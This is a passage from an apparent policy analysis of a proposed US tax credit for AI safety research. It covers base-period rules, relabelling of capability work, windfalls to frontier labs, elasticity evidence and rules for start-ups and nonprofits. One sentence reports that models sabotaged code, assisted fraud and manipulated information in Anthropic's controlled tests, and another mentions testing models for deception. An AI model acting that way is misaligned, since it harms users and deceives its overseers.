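Enforcing the rule requires old records that the firm must supply. The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) says firms may not estimate their base-year ratio of research to sales by extrapolating from recent years. It tells examiners to ask why that ratio is much lower than the current one, whether old annual reports support the figures, and whether the firm used the same figures in earlier claims.

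A firm without records can lose the whole credit. The guide cites *Research, Inc. v. United States*, a 1995 case about the earlier credit with a moving-average base. The company claimed the costs of certain special projects. It admitted doing similar projects in the base period but had destroyed the records of their costs. The court disallowed the credit because it couldn't measure the increase.

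The IRS also tells examiners that correcting the old ratio may make little or no difference when the minimum base applies, because that base depends only on current spending. This is one reason for Congress to include a minimum base in a safety credit. If a lab with $100 million of safety spending hid all its past spending, a 20% incremental credit would pay it $20 million without a minimum base and $10 million with one. But a minimum base also lowers the marginal rate for honest labs that grow quickly.

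### Moving the work to a company with no history

A new company has no past spending, so a base built from its own history starts at zero. Under the older rules reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a new company counted its research spending in the missing years as zero and used half of its current research spending as a minimum base. At the original 25% rate, it would have earned a credit of 12.5% of its first-year research spending, while an established company with a steady research budget would have earned nothing. If the law had treated every company separately, a firm could have moved its researchers into a new subsidiary whenever its base caught up with its current spending.

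Section 41 prevents this by treating companies under common control as a single taxpayer. For a corporate group, control means more than 50% ownership, a lower threshold than the 80% in the definition the law borrows, so the rule covers more groups. The same principle applies to unincorporated businesses. Transfers within the group generally don't count.

The current regulation also applies the start-up test to the whole group. In its example, one company in a group had research but no sales in 1983, while another had sales but no research. Each company is a start-up by itself, but the group is not. Similarly, a group with research in each of the previous three years has to use the ordinary ASC formula, even if one of its companies is new.

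An older example in the Code of Federal Regulations shows how strict aggregation can be. Three companies in a group increased their research, but none of them received a credit because the group's total fell. Under the same rule, a safety credit would pay nothing to a technology group that moved safety researchers between subsidiaries. A lab that put its safety team into a joint venture might escape the rule if it held no more than half of the venture's shares, so Congress may want a broader definition of control.

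The ASC's low starting rate adds some protection. A company with no spending history earns a credit of 6% of its spending, while one with a steady budget earns 7%, so an established firm has little reason to start over as a new company.

#### Buying, selling and hiring back a team

Buying another company could also look like growth in safety spending. If a lab with a steady safety budget of $100 million a year bought a start-up that spent $20 million a year on safety, the lab's spending would rise to $120 million, although the two companies together would be doing no more research than before. A 20% credit on spending above the lab's old level would pay it $4 million.

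Section 41 requires the buyer to add the acquired business's past research spending to its own. In this example, the base would rise to $120 million and the credit would disappear. For the year of the purchase, the law adjusts the figures by the number of days the buyer owned the business. The seller can remove the same spending from its history if it gives the buyer the information needed for the calculation.

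A lab could also exploit the seller's adjustment by selling its safety team to reduce its base, then hiring the team back as a contractor. To prevent this, Section 41 requires the seller to add back some or all of the past research spending it removed if it pays the buyer for research within the three tax years after the year of sale. This rule applies to the fixed-base percentage in the regular credit, so a safety credit with a different base would need its own version.

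These rules apply when a firm acquires a business or a separate unit of one. If a lab hired the start-up's researchers individually without buying the company, the rules might not apply, and the lab could report all their salaries as growth. This would be hard to prevent without also penalising ordinary hiring.

#### Moving costs between credits

A lab that could use either the general research credit or a safety credit might also try to divide its past research spending between them. Suppose it spends a steady $1 billion a year on research and begins to claim $100 million of it under a safety credit that excludes those costs from the general one. Under the ASC, it would receive $56 million on the other $900 million if its base still included all its past research, but $63 million if it could remove past safety research from the base.

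The stricter treatment has a precedent. In *Technical Advice Memorandum 201740018* (2017), the IRS concluded that a company's past spending on clinical testing had to stay in the base for the research credit, even though it also qualified for the orphan drug credit, because leaving it out would distort the incremental design.

### Why safety spending is hard to check

The IRS can compare a firm's general research claim with its earlier claims. It can't do this for safety spending, because labs have never had to report it separately for tax purposes. If Congress required the standard of proof in the *Research, Inc.* case, labs that had kept no separate accounts of safety spending could lose the credit. If Congress accepted estimates, every lab would have a reason to underestimate its past safety spending, because a lower figure would mean a larger credit.

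Examiners could borrow an idea from the IRS guide and compare a lab's figures with its public statements. A lab that had advertised a large investment in safety would find it awkward to report a small base. But labs seldom have to put a dollar figure on such statements, so the comparison would probably catch only the most obvious cases.

Even with good records, safety research can be hard to separate from product development because much of the work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capabilities, so a lab can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The boundary is even less clear under the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal, because one of the areas Haykel lists is research on how people and AI interact, which could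 cover a good deal of ordinary product design.

Section 41's rule for salaries could add to the problem. If substantially all of an employee's work in a year is qualified research, the firm counts the whole salary. If a safety credit used the same rule, a lab could count the full salary of a researcher who spent nearly all her time on safety and the rest on a product launch. That would be convenient for honest labs, but it would also give labs a reason to round up the time their staff spend on safety.

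Experience with the general research credit suggests that a definition alone won't settle these questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016), companies, courts and the IRS have repeatedly disagreed over what counts as research, even after the IRS issued final regulations on the definition in December 2003. Safety research is a newer and less settled category than research in general.

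Computing may be the easiest cost to shift, because safety and capability teams often share machines. Suppose a lab rents $500 million of computing and estimates that 10% of it goes to safety. Raising the estimate to 12% adds $10 million to its reported safety spending and earns an extra $2 million from a 20% volume-based credit. It may also be unclear which team a cost belongs to. If a lab spends $100 million training a commercial model and its safety team then studies that model, the lab might try to count part of the training cost as safety research.

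Under Section 41, a firm generally can't count rent it pays to an affiliate for equipment the group owns, and it loses some or all of its claim for rented computers if the group rents out substantially identical ones. These rules would stop a cloud company from creating safety spending by charging rent to its own AI lab, but they don't help divide the cost of a rented cluster between two teams.

The law also lets the Treasury write regulations against distortions caused by changes in a firm's accounting methods. With a similar power under a safety credit, the Treasury could require any lab that changes how it divides its computing to recalculate its base years by the new method.

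Congress could also require labs to register safety projects before starting them, with a budget and a method for measuring their computing use. Registration would make it harder for labs to search finished projects for ones that could pass as safety research. It would also gradually create the records that the IRS now lacks. But a lab could still register a new capability project as safety research.

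### Would labs bother?

Arbel says the most serious objection to a safety subsidy is that safety research is hard to separate from capability research. In response, he relies partly on audits. He also argues that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy towards capability research would be irrational and could damage a lab's reputation.

He is probably right about schemes that disrupt research. A lab racing to release its next model is unlikely to delay $20 million of experiments by a year for a $5 million credit, or to move its safety team into a new company every few years.

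But relabelling existing work is simple. The lab's tax department can go through current projects and add those that arguably fit the definition, without diverting any money or changing any research. In the earlier example, adding $50 million of capability work to the claim earns the lab $10 million a year under a 20% volume-based credit, and the main drawbacks are paperwork and the risk of an audit.

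The risk of being caught would have to be very high to make it irrational for a lab to relabel other research as safety research. Suppose a lab that was caught in an audit would lose its $10 million credit and pay a $2 million penalty. It would still expect to gain from relabelling unless its chance of being caught was above 83%. If the project really does serve both safety and another purpose, the lab may also be able to argue reasonably that it did nothing wrong.

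The lab's reputation would suffer only if other people found out. Haykel's publication requirement would help, but it would help more if labs also had to publish what each project cost. Otherwise, a lab could claim $50 million for a project and publish a good safety paper that had cost $1 million.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the economists Hall and Van Reenen warned in a 1999 review of the general credit that estimates of its effect could be too high because firms had an incentive to reclassify other spending as research. Measured growth in safety spending after a new credit could be overstated for the same reason.

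Relabelling could also defeat Arbel's main purpose of changing where labs spend their next dollar. In the earlier example, a research director chose a safety project over an otherwise more valuable capability project because a 20% safety credit added $2 million to the safety project's value. If the lab can label the capability project as safety research too, the credit adds $2 million to both, and the director chooses the capability project.

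## Payments to frontier labs for safety work they already do

A lab that reports its safety spending honestly can still collect a credit for research it would have done anyway. The size of this windfall depends on how much the leading AI labs already spend on safety and how much more they would spend if a credit made safety research cheaper. Economists have studied how large firms respond to research credits, but very little information about the labs' safety budgets is public.

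### What the labs spend now

No frontier lab appears to publish an annual budget for safety research, and no count of safety staff seems to allow a fair comparison between labs. The most useful figures are for computing at Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 as it prepared to go public.

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The company spent $2.38 billion of this on serving customers and up to $640 million on free access to Claude, its AI model. Tom's Hardware estimates that the rest, at least $5.93 billion, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

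Using Anthropic's own documents, the economist Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that safety work took about 6% of the company's research computing in a single week of 2026. If the same share applied to the whole $5.93 billion, Anthropic would have spent about $356 million on safety computing in six months. This estimate is rough because the week may not have been typical and the $5.93 billion includes work that Anthropic may not count as research. It also leaves out salaries.

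A 6% share means Anthropic used about 16 times as much research computing for other purposes as for safety. That is near the bottom of the range Eyal-Cohen and Arbel claim, tens to hundreds of times. Their abstract gives no source, year or definition of safety spending for this range, so it is best treated as an estimate. Other labs could have much higher ratios, but they don't seem to publish the figures needed to check.

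The table applies three possible ratios to Anthropic's $5.93 billion to show how much the uncertainty matters. It assumes that all the safety computing would qualify for a 20% volume-based credit. The dollar figures are calculations, not reported budgets.

| Other computing per dollar of safety computing | Safety share | Safety computing in six months | 20% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9% | $539 million | $108 million |
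| $16 | 6% | $356 million | $71 million |
| $100 | 1% | $59 million | $12 million |

A volume-based credit therefore costs the government the least if labs neglect safety as badly as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel believe. If the 6% week is typical, the government would pay Anthropic six times as much as in the last row for safety research it already does.

### What a flat rate buys

For a volume-based credit, the additionality ratio is slightly below the user-cost elasticity because the government also pays the credit on the new research:

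> Additionality ratio = *e* ÷ (1 + *e* × *c*)

Here *c* is the credit rate and *e* is the elasticity. At a 20% rate, an elasticity of 0.5 gives about 45 cents of new research per dollar of credit, the same as for the lab in the earlier examples that raises its spending from $100 million to $110 million.

With a strong response, at an elasticity of 1.4, the lab would spend $128 million. The 20% volume-based credit would cost $25.6 million, and each dollar of lost revenue would buy about $1.09 of new research. Yet $20 million of the credit, or 78%, would still be a windfall for research the lab had planned anyway.

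The effect on a lab's priorities would also be modest. If a lab now spends 6% of its research budget on safety and keeps that budget constant, a 20% credit would raise the share to 6.6% with an elasticity of 0.5 and to 7.7% with an elasticity of 1.4. Gan cites Bengio and colleagues, who call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### Evidence on large firms

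The best evidence on which elasticity to use for a large company comes from *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines why studies of individual firms find much larger effects than studies of whole countries.

The data come from research surveys and tax records covering about 35,000 firms a year between 2000 and 2021 in 19 OECD countries, not including the United States. The main results use 14 of the countries. Eleven had research tax incentives and usable tax records, and the other three had no incentive but helped show how research spending was changing in each industry.

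The firms' records are confidential, so the researchers couldn't pool them across countries. They ran the same program on each country's data and compared averages for groups of firms in the same country, industry and size class.

The researchers calculated each firm's after-tax price for another dollar of research, allowing for caps, special rates for small firms and whether the firm claimed the tax relief, since fewer than half of eligible firms did. But a firm can change this price by spending more, for example by going over a cap. To isolate the effect of policy, the researchers applied each year's new rules to the firm's earlier spending and used only the resulting price changes. They then measured how research spending in each group moved with those changes.

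The estimated elasticity was about 1 for all firms together but varied greatly by firm size. The last column below applies the formula for a 20% volume-based credit to these estimates.

| Firm size | Employees | Elasticity | New research per dollar of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 to 49 | 1.3 | $1.03 |
| Medium | 50 to 249 | 1.0 | $0.83 |
| Large | 250 or more | 0.3 | $0.28 |

The estimate for large firms is not statistically different from zero. Firms that devoted more of their workforce to research also responded less, with an elasticity of 0.7 compared with 1.2 for the rest. For firms that were both large and research-intensive, as frontier labs are, Appelt and colleagues describe the elasticity as essentially zero, though their rounded figures imply about 0.2, which would mean 19 cents of new research per dollar.

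Rao and Simcoe list slightly higher elasticities for the same study: 1.4 for small firms, 1.2 for medium ones and 0.5 for large ones. With these figures, a 20% credit would buy $1.09 of research per dollar from small firms and 45 cents from large ones.

Appelt and colleagues calculate that a dollar of tax relief produced about 60 cents of new research on average across the countries studied, although they give 66 cents in their conclusion. The result ranged from 35 to 80 cents, depending mainly on which firms received the money. Their formula differs slightly from the one above because it measures how much research a small increase in an existing credit would produce. At a 20% rate and an elasticity of 0.5, it gives 56 cents instead of 45.

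The average could be lower in the United States. Large firms received about half of the tax relief in the countries Appelt and colleagues studied, whereas Rao and Simcoe report that corporations with receipts above $250 million claim more than 85% of US research credits. If large firms received 85% of a 20% volume-based credit, and each dollar led to 28 cents of added research at those firms and $1.03 at the rest, the average would be about 40 cents. This estimate is rough because Appelt and colleagues define large firms by employees, while Rao and Simcoe use receipts.

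The Congressional Research Service is more optimistic, citing recent estimates of the elasticity between 2 and 4. Appelt and colleagues explain why such high figures may not apply to the largest firms. Some of the studies give every firm equal weight, so the many small firms dominate the result. Others examine tax changes that affected only small or medium-sized firms.

#### Why size matters

Appelt and colleagues think small firms respond more to tax credits because they have trouble raising money. A bank can't easily take a researcher's salary as security for a loan, so a credit may let a small firm start a project it couldn't otherwise finance. A large firm can usually pay for a worthwhile project without the credit.

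Two of their results support this explanation. Small firms responded more strongly than large ones in spending on research staff and materials, but not in spending on machinery and buildings, which a lender can seize and sell. Groups with younger firms also responded more, and young firms tend to have less money and fewer assets.

The researchers found that large firms took longer to adjust, but their estimated long-run response was still much weaker than that of small firms. Allowing for government research grants didn't change this pattern.

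### Whether frontier labs would respond the same way

A shortage of cash probably does not limit safety research at the largest labs. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A credit worth tens of millions of dollars would not let a lab with that much money fund any safety project it couldn't already afford.

Computing is scarcer than money for frontier labs. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it has, so a chip assigned to a safety team can't be used to serve customers or train a new model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers, or about $6.84 of revenue per dollar of that computing. The next customer would probably bring in less than the average one, but a 20-cent credit is still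 small compared with the revenue that a lab might give up by moving a dollar of computing to safety.

More money can't quickly relieve the shortage. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its computing under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the capacity. In the short run, a safety credit would mostly affect how a lab divides the computing it has already ordered.

The best reason to think that labs might respond more than the large-firm estimates suggest is that a safety credit would make safety research cheaper relative to other research. Those estimates measure changes in a firm's total research, but a lab that doesn't want to increase its total might still move a team from capability to safety. Rao and Simcoe cite evidence from Rao's study of US tax returns that firms favour spending that qualifies for the research credit over other research spending.

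There appears to be no estimate of how readily firms switch between safety and capability research. The elasticity could be well above 0.3 if many projects are close substitutes. But projects that are easy to swap often serve both purposes, so some of the apparent response would be firms relabelling capability research as safety research.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

AI labs are growing too quickly for their past budgets to be a good guide to what they would spend without a credit. Suppose a lab spent $25 million, $50 million and $100 million on safety in the last three years and would spend $200 million this year without a credit. The ASC formula pays 14% of spending above half of the three-year average, which is about $29 million here. The lab would collect 14% of the remaining $171 million, or about $24 million, without doing any extra research.

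The next table follows the growing lab for three years. I assume that its budget keeps doubling and that the credit has no effect on the budget, so every dollar of credit shown is a windfall.

| Credit | $200 million of spending | $400 million | $800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASC formula | $24 million | $48 million | $96 million |
| 20% above a fixed base of $100 million | $20 million | $60 million | $140 million |
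| Flat 8.2% | $16 million | $33 million | $66 million |
| Flat 20% | $40 million | $80 million | $160 million |

The ASC costs more than the flat 8.2% credit, as it did in the earlier comparison of growing firms. The fixed base saves $20 million a year compared with the flat 20% credit. That saving is half of the flat 20% credit's cost in the first year but an eighth in the third.

Doubling is a plausible assumption. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety work had made up 6% of that spending in both periods, safety spending would have grown from $72 million to $356 million without any change in the company's priorities. A 20% credit on safety spending above a fixed base of $72 million would have paid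 Anthropic about $57 million for that growth in the first half of 2026 alone.

A base set at 6% of total research computing would have risen as the company grew, so the company would have received no credit. This is an advantage over a fixed base, despite the drawbacks discussed earlier.

Rapid growth would also make the credit hard to evaluate. If safety spending tripled after Congress passed the credit, supporters could cite the increase as proof of success even if much of it came from cheaper capital, more customers or larger models. To measure the credit's effect, researchers would need a comparison group, which they probably wouldn't have because there are only a few frontier labs and all of them would be eligible.

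### Safety work with other causes

Labs also do safety research because unsafe models cause them problems. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that AI models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in Anthropic's controlled tests. A company that sells its model to other businesses has strong reasons to fix such behaviour even without a tax credit.

Labs sometimes accept much larger costs than a credit would cover. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026), Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns while it was racing to meet demand for Claude. The safeguards needed to resume such a project are worth far more to a lab than 20% of their cost, so the lab would almost certainly pay for them without a credit.

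Public commitments are weaker evidence. thezvi notes that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would examine its work from within, even if other companies don't. A credit that covered the evaluators' costs would probably pay for something Anthropic would do anyway. But OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing to safety and, by Arbel's account, never delivered most of it, so a credit could still affect whether a lab keeps its promise.

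Laws can also make safety spending compulsory. An audit law of the kind Illinois has taken up would lead labs to pay for some checks with or without a tax credit. Suppose such a law required a lab with a $100 million safety budget to spend another $30 million on testing and outside audits, all of which qualified for the credit. A 20% volume-based credit would pay $6 million towards the cost of complying, and so would a 20% credit on spending above a fixed base of $100 million. Setting a base therefore doesn't prevent the credit from paying for growth that a law already requires.

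Congress could exclude legally required work from the safety credit. Tax officials would then have to decide how much of a lab's testing went beyond the legal minimum, which might be difficult if the law only required "reasonable" precautions. Each new state safety requirement would also shrink the federal credit labs could claim, giving them another reason to oppose such requirements. Congress could more simply exclude routine audits and compliance testing by name and continue to cover research into better methods.

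### When extra money raises pay

A credit can increase spending on safety research without producing more of it. Rao and Simcoe describe a 1998 argument by the economist Goolsbee that more government support for research may mainly raise the wages of scientists and engineers if their supply can't expand easily.

Suppose a lab employs 100 safety researchers at a cost of $1 million each, and a 20% volume-based credit leads it to raise its budget to $110 million. If it can find suitable people at the same pay, it hires ten more. The credit costs $22 million, or $2.2 million for each new researcher. If competition between labs raises everyone's pay by 5%, the larger budget pays for fewer than 105 researchers, and the credit costs about $4.6 million for each new one. If no more researchers are available, pay rises by 10% and the lab still has the same 100 people doing the same work.

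The measured additionality ratio is 45 cents in all three cases because it counts only dollars, so a study based on tax returns would not show how the cases differ.

An incremental credit can still pay a lab for work it already does, because higher salaries count as growth in research spending. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on its safety team. If the market rate for safety researchers rose by 20% for reasons unrelated to the credit, the same team would cost $120 million. A 20% credit on spending above a fixed base of $100 million would then pay the lab $4 million. Congress could raise the base in line with researchers' pay, but it would need a reliable index of salaries in a small and unusual labour market.

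The supply of safety researchers may be more flexible than Goolsbee's argument suggests. A lab can retrain some of its own engineers, and higher pay should attract people from other fields after a few years. But some of the new staff would come from universities and non-profit organisations, which don't pay the corporate income tax and so would gain little from the credit. Part of the growth in the labs' safety staff would therefore be offset by staff losses at those organisations.

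### When a windfall is worth paying

A credit can still be good policy if it buys less than a dollar of research for each dollar of lost tax revenue. Rao and Simcoe give the example of a project that costs $10 and is worth $4 to the firm but $20 to society. The government should be willing to pay the missing $6. But the whole $6 in this example goes to a project that would not happen otherwise, while most of a volume-based safety credit would go to projects that would happen anyway.

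The case for paying the windfall depends partly on whether money that goes to a lab's shareholders counts as a loss. Under a strict test, it does, and the credit passes only if the new safety research it produces benefits people outside the lab by at least as much as the credit costs. If a dollar of credit buys 45 cents of new research, each dollar of that research must bring outsiders about $2.20 in benefits.

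A more lenient test treats the windfall as a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, who are also members of the public, so the main loss is the economic harm done by the taxes that pay for it. Suppose this harm is 30 cents per dollar of revenue. The lab in the earlier example also values its new research at only 90 cents per dollar on average, so outside benefits must cover the other 10 cents. The table shows the outside benefits needed under each test.

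| 20% credit | New research per dollar of credit | Needed under the strict test | Needed under the lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume-based, elasticity 0.3 | $0.28 | $3.53 | $1.16 |
| Volume-based, elasticity 0.5 | $0.45 | $2.20 | $0.76 |
| Volume-based, elasticity 1.4 | $1.09 | $0.91 | $0.37 |
| Above a correct fixed base | $5.00 | $0.20 | $0.16 |

The general estimate is that society's return on research is two to four times the firm's own, which implies outside benefits of roughly $1 to $3 per dollar of research. With the large-firm elasticity of 0.3, a volume-based credit would fail the strict test throughout that range but pass the lenient one unless the benefits were close to $1.

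Safety research could have much larger benefits than other research, because a serious AI accident could harm many people who have no connection to the lab. But a tax credit has to be judged by the value of the extra research it produces, not the value of all safety research. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated computing, such as what it learns from watching its released models. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and the 10% increase in the lab example would speed it up by about 2.4%. These figures rest on modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they show why creating a lab's first safety team may matter much more than slightly enlarging an existing one.

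The outside benefits would also be smaller if the extra research made models more powerful as well as safer, or if labs kept useful results from each other. Requiring labs to publish their results would reduce this secrecy, although some security research has to stay private.

Even if the benefits are large enough, the government should pay the windfall only if it can't get the same research for less. The $22 million that buys $10 million of new research from the lab could instead fund up to $22 million of research at universities and non-profits through grants. Those researchers would often lack the labs' computing power and access to unreleased models, so a credit makes most sense for safety work that only the labs can do.

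## New entrants and firms without taxable profits

A new safety company has no past spending from which to calculate a base. Congress can set the base at zero, assume a figure, or phase in the company's own spending record as it builds one. This choice determines how much credit the company earns. But most start-ups and some very large labs owe no income tax, so they may be unable to use the credit for years.

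### Choosing a base for a company with no history

Suppose a start-up spends a steady $4 million a year on safety, and Congress pays 20% of spending above the average of the previous three years, counting missing years as zero. The start-up receives $800,000 in its first year, the same as under a flat 20% credit. As its own spending enters the average, the credit falls to $533,000 in the second year, $267,000 in the third and zero in the fourth.

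A permanent base of zero has the opposite fault of favoring start-ups over older labs. If the start-up grew until it spent $100 million a year on safety, it would collect $20 million annually, while an older lab with the same budget and a fixed base of $100 million would get nothing.

An assumed base could deny the credit to some newcomers. If Congress set the base at 3% of average receipts, a software company with average receipts of $200 million would have a base of $6 million. It would earn no credit for a new safety team costing $4 million, while a start-up with the same team and no sales would have a base of zero.

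### The start-up rules in section 41

A company normally has to be carrying on a business to claim the research credit. The Internal Revenue Code waives this condition for a start-up's in-house research if it plans to use the results in a future business. The waiver doesn't extend to contract research, so a start-up that isn't yet in business can count its own researchers' pay but not what it pays an outside evaluator.

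For the regular credit, the law treats a company as a start-up if its first year with both research spending and sales was after 1983. Most AI labs probably qualify. A start-up's fixed-base percentage is 3% in each of its first five years of research spending. In the sixth year, the percentage becomes one-sixth of the company's recent ratio of research spending to sales. The fraction rises by one-sixth each year until the eleventh year, when the full ratio applies. The company can then calculate that ratio from any five years between its fifth and tenth, so it will pick the ones with the lowest ratio.

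The table follows a company with constant sales of $100 million and constant research spending of $12 million.

| Year of research | Fixed-base percentage | Base | Regular credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3% | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| 6 | 2% | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| 7 | 4% | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| 8 | 6% | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| 9 | 8% | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| 10 | 10% | $10 million | $0.4 million |
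| 11 and after | 12% | $12 million | None |

For the first eight years, the company's base is the minimum, half of its current research spending. After that, the base depends on the company's own record, and the credit disappears. Growth delays this because the base uses average receipts from the previous four years. If sales and research spending both grew by 50% a year, the minimum base would still apply in year eleven, and the company would keep a credit of 10% of its research spending.

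### A start-up with $4 million of research

Suppose the $4 million start-up is in its first year and spends $3 million on salaries and $1 million on rented computing, all of which qualifies for the general research credit. According to the Treasury regulation published by FindLaw, a company in its first year has average past receipts of zero. Its base, at 3% of those receipts, would also be zero, so the minimum base of $2 million applies and the regular credit is $400,000. The ASC would be 6% of $4 million, or $240,000.

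The 6% rate applies if a company had no qualifying spending in any one of the previous three years. A new company therefore first meets the ordinary 14% formula in its fourth year. If the start-up adds $2 million of research each year and still has no sales, its credits are:

| Year | Research spending | Regular credit | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $400,000 | $240,000 |
| 2 | $6 million | $600,000 | $360,000 |
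| 3 | $8 million | $800,000 | $480,000 |
| 4 | $10 million | $1,000,000 | $980,000 |

The ASC doubles in the fourth year because average spending in the first three years is only $6 million. If spending had stayed at $4 million, the fourth-year ASC would have been $280,000.

The ASC's marginal rates in the early years are below 6%. Another dollar of research in the third year earns 6 cents but raises the base in years four, five and six, which reduces later credits by 7 cents in total. At 5% interest, the marginal rate is about 4% in the first year, 2% in the second and slightly below zero in the third. The regular credit gives this start-up 10 cents for each extra dollar, so it is the better choice until the company has substantial sales. Unlike an older firm, the start-up doesn't need records from the 1980s to claim the regular credit.

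A company with no profits also has an easier choice between a smaller credit and a smaller deduction. Choosing the smaller credit would reduce its $400,000 credit to $316,000. If it gives up $400,000 of deductions instead, it keeps the full credit and loses $84,000 in tax savings that it couldn't have used until it made a profit.

### When a company owes too little tax

The research credit belongs to a group of 41 business credits that share one limit. Under the formula in the Congressional Research Service's *The General Business Credit* (2026), a corporation must pay at least a quarter of its regular tax above $25,000, however many credits it has. In its first profitable year, a start-up with a $1 million tax bill could therefore use up to $756,250 of credits.

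The start-up can carry the rest back one year or forward up to 20, but a delayed credit is worth less. If it waits eight years to use its $400,000, the credit is worth about $236,000 today at the 6.82% interest rate used earlier. Investors in a risky company might want a 20% return, which would reduce the value to $93,000. If the company fails before it makes a profit, the credit is worth nothing.

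#### The payroll-tax offset

Congress has partly dealt with this by letting small start-ups use the credit against employer payroll taxes, which they owe even when they lose money. The annual cap is $500,000, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025). Congress doubled it from $250,000 for tax years beginning after 2022, and the Congressional Research Service gives the new figure in one passage and the old one in another.

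To use the offset, a company must have less than $5 million of gross receipts in the current year and must have had none before the five-year period ending with that year. It can choose the offset for at most five years. The receipts test covers a company's whole group, so a start-up would lose access if a frontier lab bought it.

The $4 million start-up may be limited by its payroll tax bill rather than by the cap. Employers pay Social Security tax of 6.2% on salaries up to an annual ceiling, and Medicare tax of 1.45%. If every salary were below the ceiling, a $3 million payroll would produce $229,500 of these taxes a year, and the first year's $400,000 credit would take about 21 months to use. It would take longer if researchers were highly paid, since much of their pay would be above the ceiling. It would also take longer if the start-up spent more of its budget on computing, which earns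 research credit but adds no payroll tax.

The money also arrives late. According to the IRS's *Research credit against payroll tax for small businesses*, the offset starts in the first calendar quarter after the company files its income tax return. If the start-up files its 2026 return in April 2027, it first saves money in the quarter beginning in July, up to 18 months after it did the research. It may need a loan to cover the gap, which such firms can find hard to get.

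The offset also stops encouraging growth above a certain size. A company with no sales and a 10% regular credit reaches the $500,000 cap with $5 million of research spending. It can only carry forward the credit on spending above that amount.

#### Cash refunds and credit sales

A refundable safety credit would avoid most of these problems. Cowx argues in *Bad breaks* that non-refundability put start-ups at a disadvantage and that the payroll offset only partly corrects this. In 2008 and 2009, Congress let corporations claim a limited refund of research credits left over from before 2006 if they gave up an accelerated depreciation allowance.

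Clean energy credits offer two further models. Tax-exempt bodies can receive some of these credits as payments, and taxable companies can sell certain credits for cash. Haykel suggests in a footnote that a safety credit for loss-making developers could be refundable, transferable or tradeable. If the start-up sold its $400,000 credit at a 10% discount, it would receive $360,000 and the buyer would keep $40,000. The government would still give up $400,000, so a refund would put more of that money into research.

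One argument against refunds is the risk of fraud. A company with no tax to pay gains little from a false claim it can only carry forward, but a refund would pay it immediately. The IRS would also struggle to recover the money if the company had closed by the time of an audit. Paying refunds only after a check would reduce this risk but further delay payments to honest start-ups.

### A frontier lab that makes a loss

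A frontier lab can have billions of dollars in sales and still report a loss for tax purposes. Deducting research costs immediately makes this more likely, because the spending that earns the credit also reduces the taxable profit the lab needs to use it. The payroll offset wouldn't help, because the lab's receipts would be far above the $5 million limit.

Suppose the lab spends $500 million on safety and earns a 20% volume-based credit of $100 million. If Congress made the safety credit part of the general business credit, the lab would have to use its older credits first. A lab with $900 million of unused credits and a later tax bill of $400 million a year could use about $300 million of credits annually, so it would need three years to clear the old ones before it could use any newer ones. If it had to wait five years in total, a 20-cent credit would be worth about 14 cents at 6.82% interest.

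Refundability would restore the full 20 cents, but the government would also pay the lab $100 million straight away, mostly for work the lab had already planned. A lab that can raise billions from investors doesn't need a refund to keep its safety team going. The argument for refunds is therefore much stronger for the start-up, and Congress could limit refunds to small companies, as Canada does with its research credit.

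### Nonprofits and research paid for by others

A nonprofit research group usually owes no income tax, so an ordinary credit gives it nothing. It can't use the payroll offset either, because the law excludes tax-exempt organisations. The Americans for Responsible Innovation memo has no separate rule for nonprofits. Haykel describes the credit as being for frontier model developers, which would also leave out a start-up that only tests other companies' models.

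A nonprofit can still benefit if a taxable lab hires it. If a 20% safety credit followed section 41 and counted only 65% of payments for contract research, a lab that paid a nonprofit $1 million would earn a credit of $130,000, compared with $200,000 for $1 million of its own researchers' salaries. The gap is smaller for whole projects, because in-house overheads and equipment don't qualify. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that excluded costs make up a quarter to a half of business research spending. An in-house project costing $1 million might therefore have $500,000 to $750,000 of qualifying costs and earn a credit of $100,000 to $150,000.

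The share rises to 75% if a scientific nonprofit does the research for the lab and at least one unrelated taxpayer. Two competing labs might meet this condition if they jointly paid such a nonprofit to develop a new way to test models for deception. The Congressional Research Service also lists a 100% share for universities, some small firms and federal laboratories, but the statute limits that share to energy research.

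Section 41's separate credit for basic research might suit some safety work better. It covers 20% of the amount above a base that a corporation pays universities and scientific nonprofits for research with no specific commercial objective. Interpretability research that fails the ordinary credit's business-use test could qualify if a lab paid a university to do it. For a corporation founded after 1983, the base is at least half of the payments, so a $1 million contract would earn at most $100,000 under this credit. The base portion, $500,000 or more, could count towards the ordinary credit.

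This credit also has a "maintenance-of-effort" rule. If a corporation cuts its general donations to universities below their past level, adjusted for inflation, the shortfall is added to its base. A company therefore can't earn more credit by renaming its usual gifts as research contracts. A safety credit could use the same rule to stop labs from converting existing donations to safety groups into contracts.

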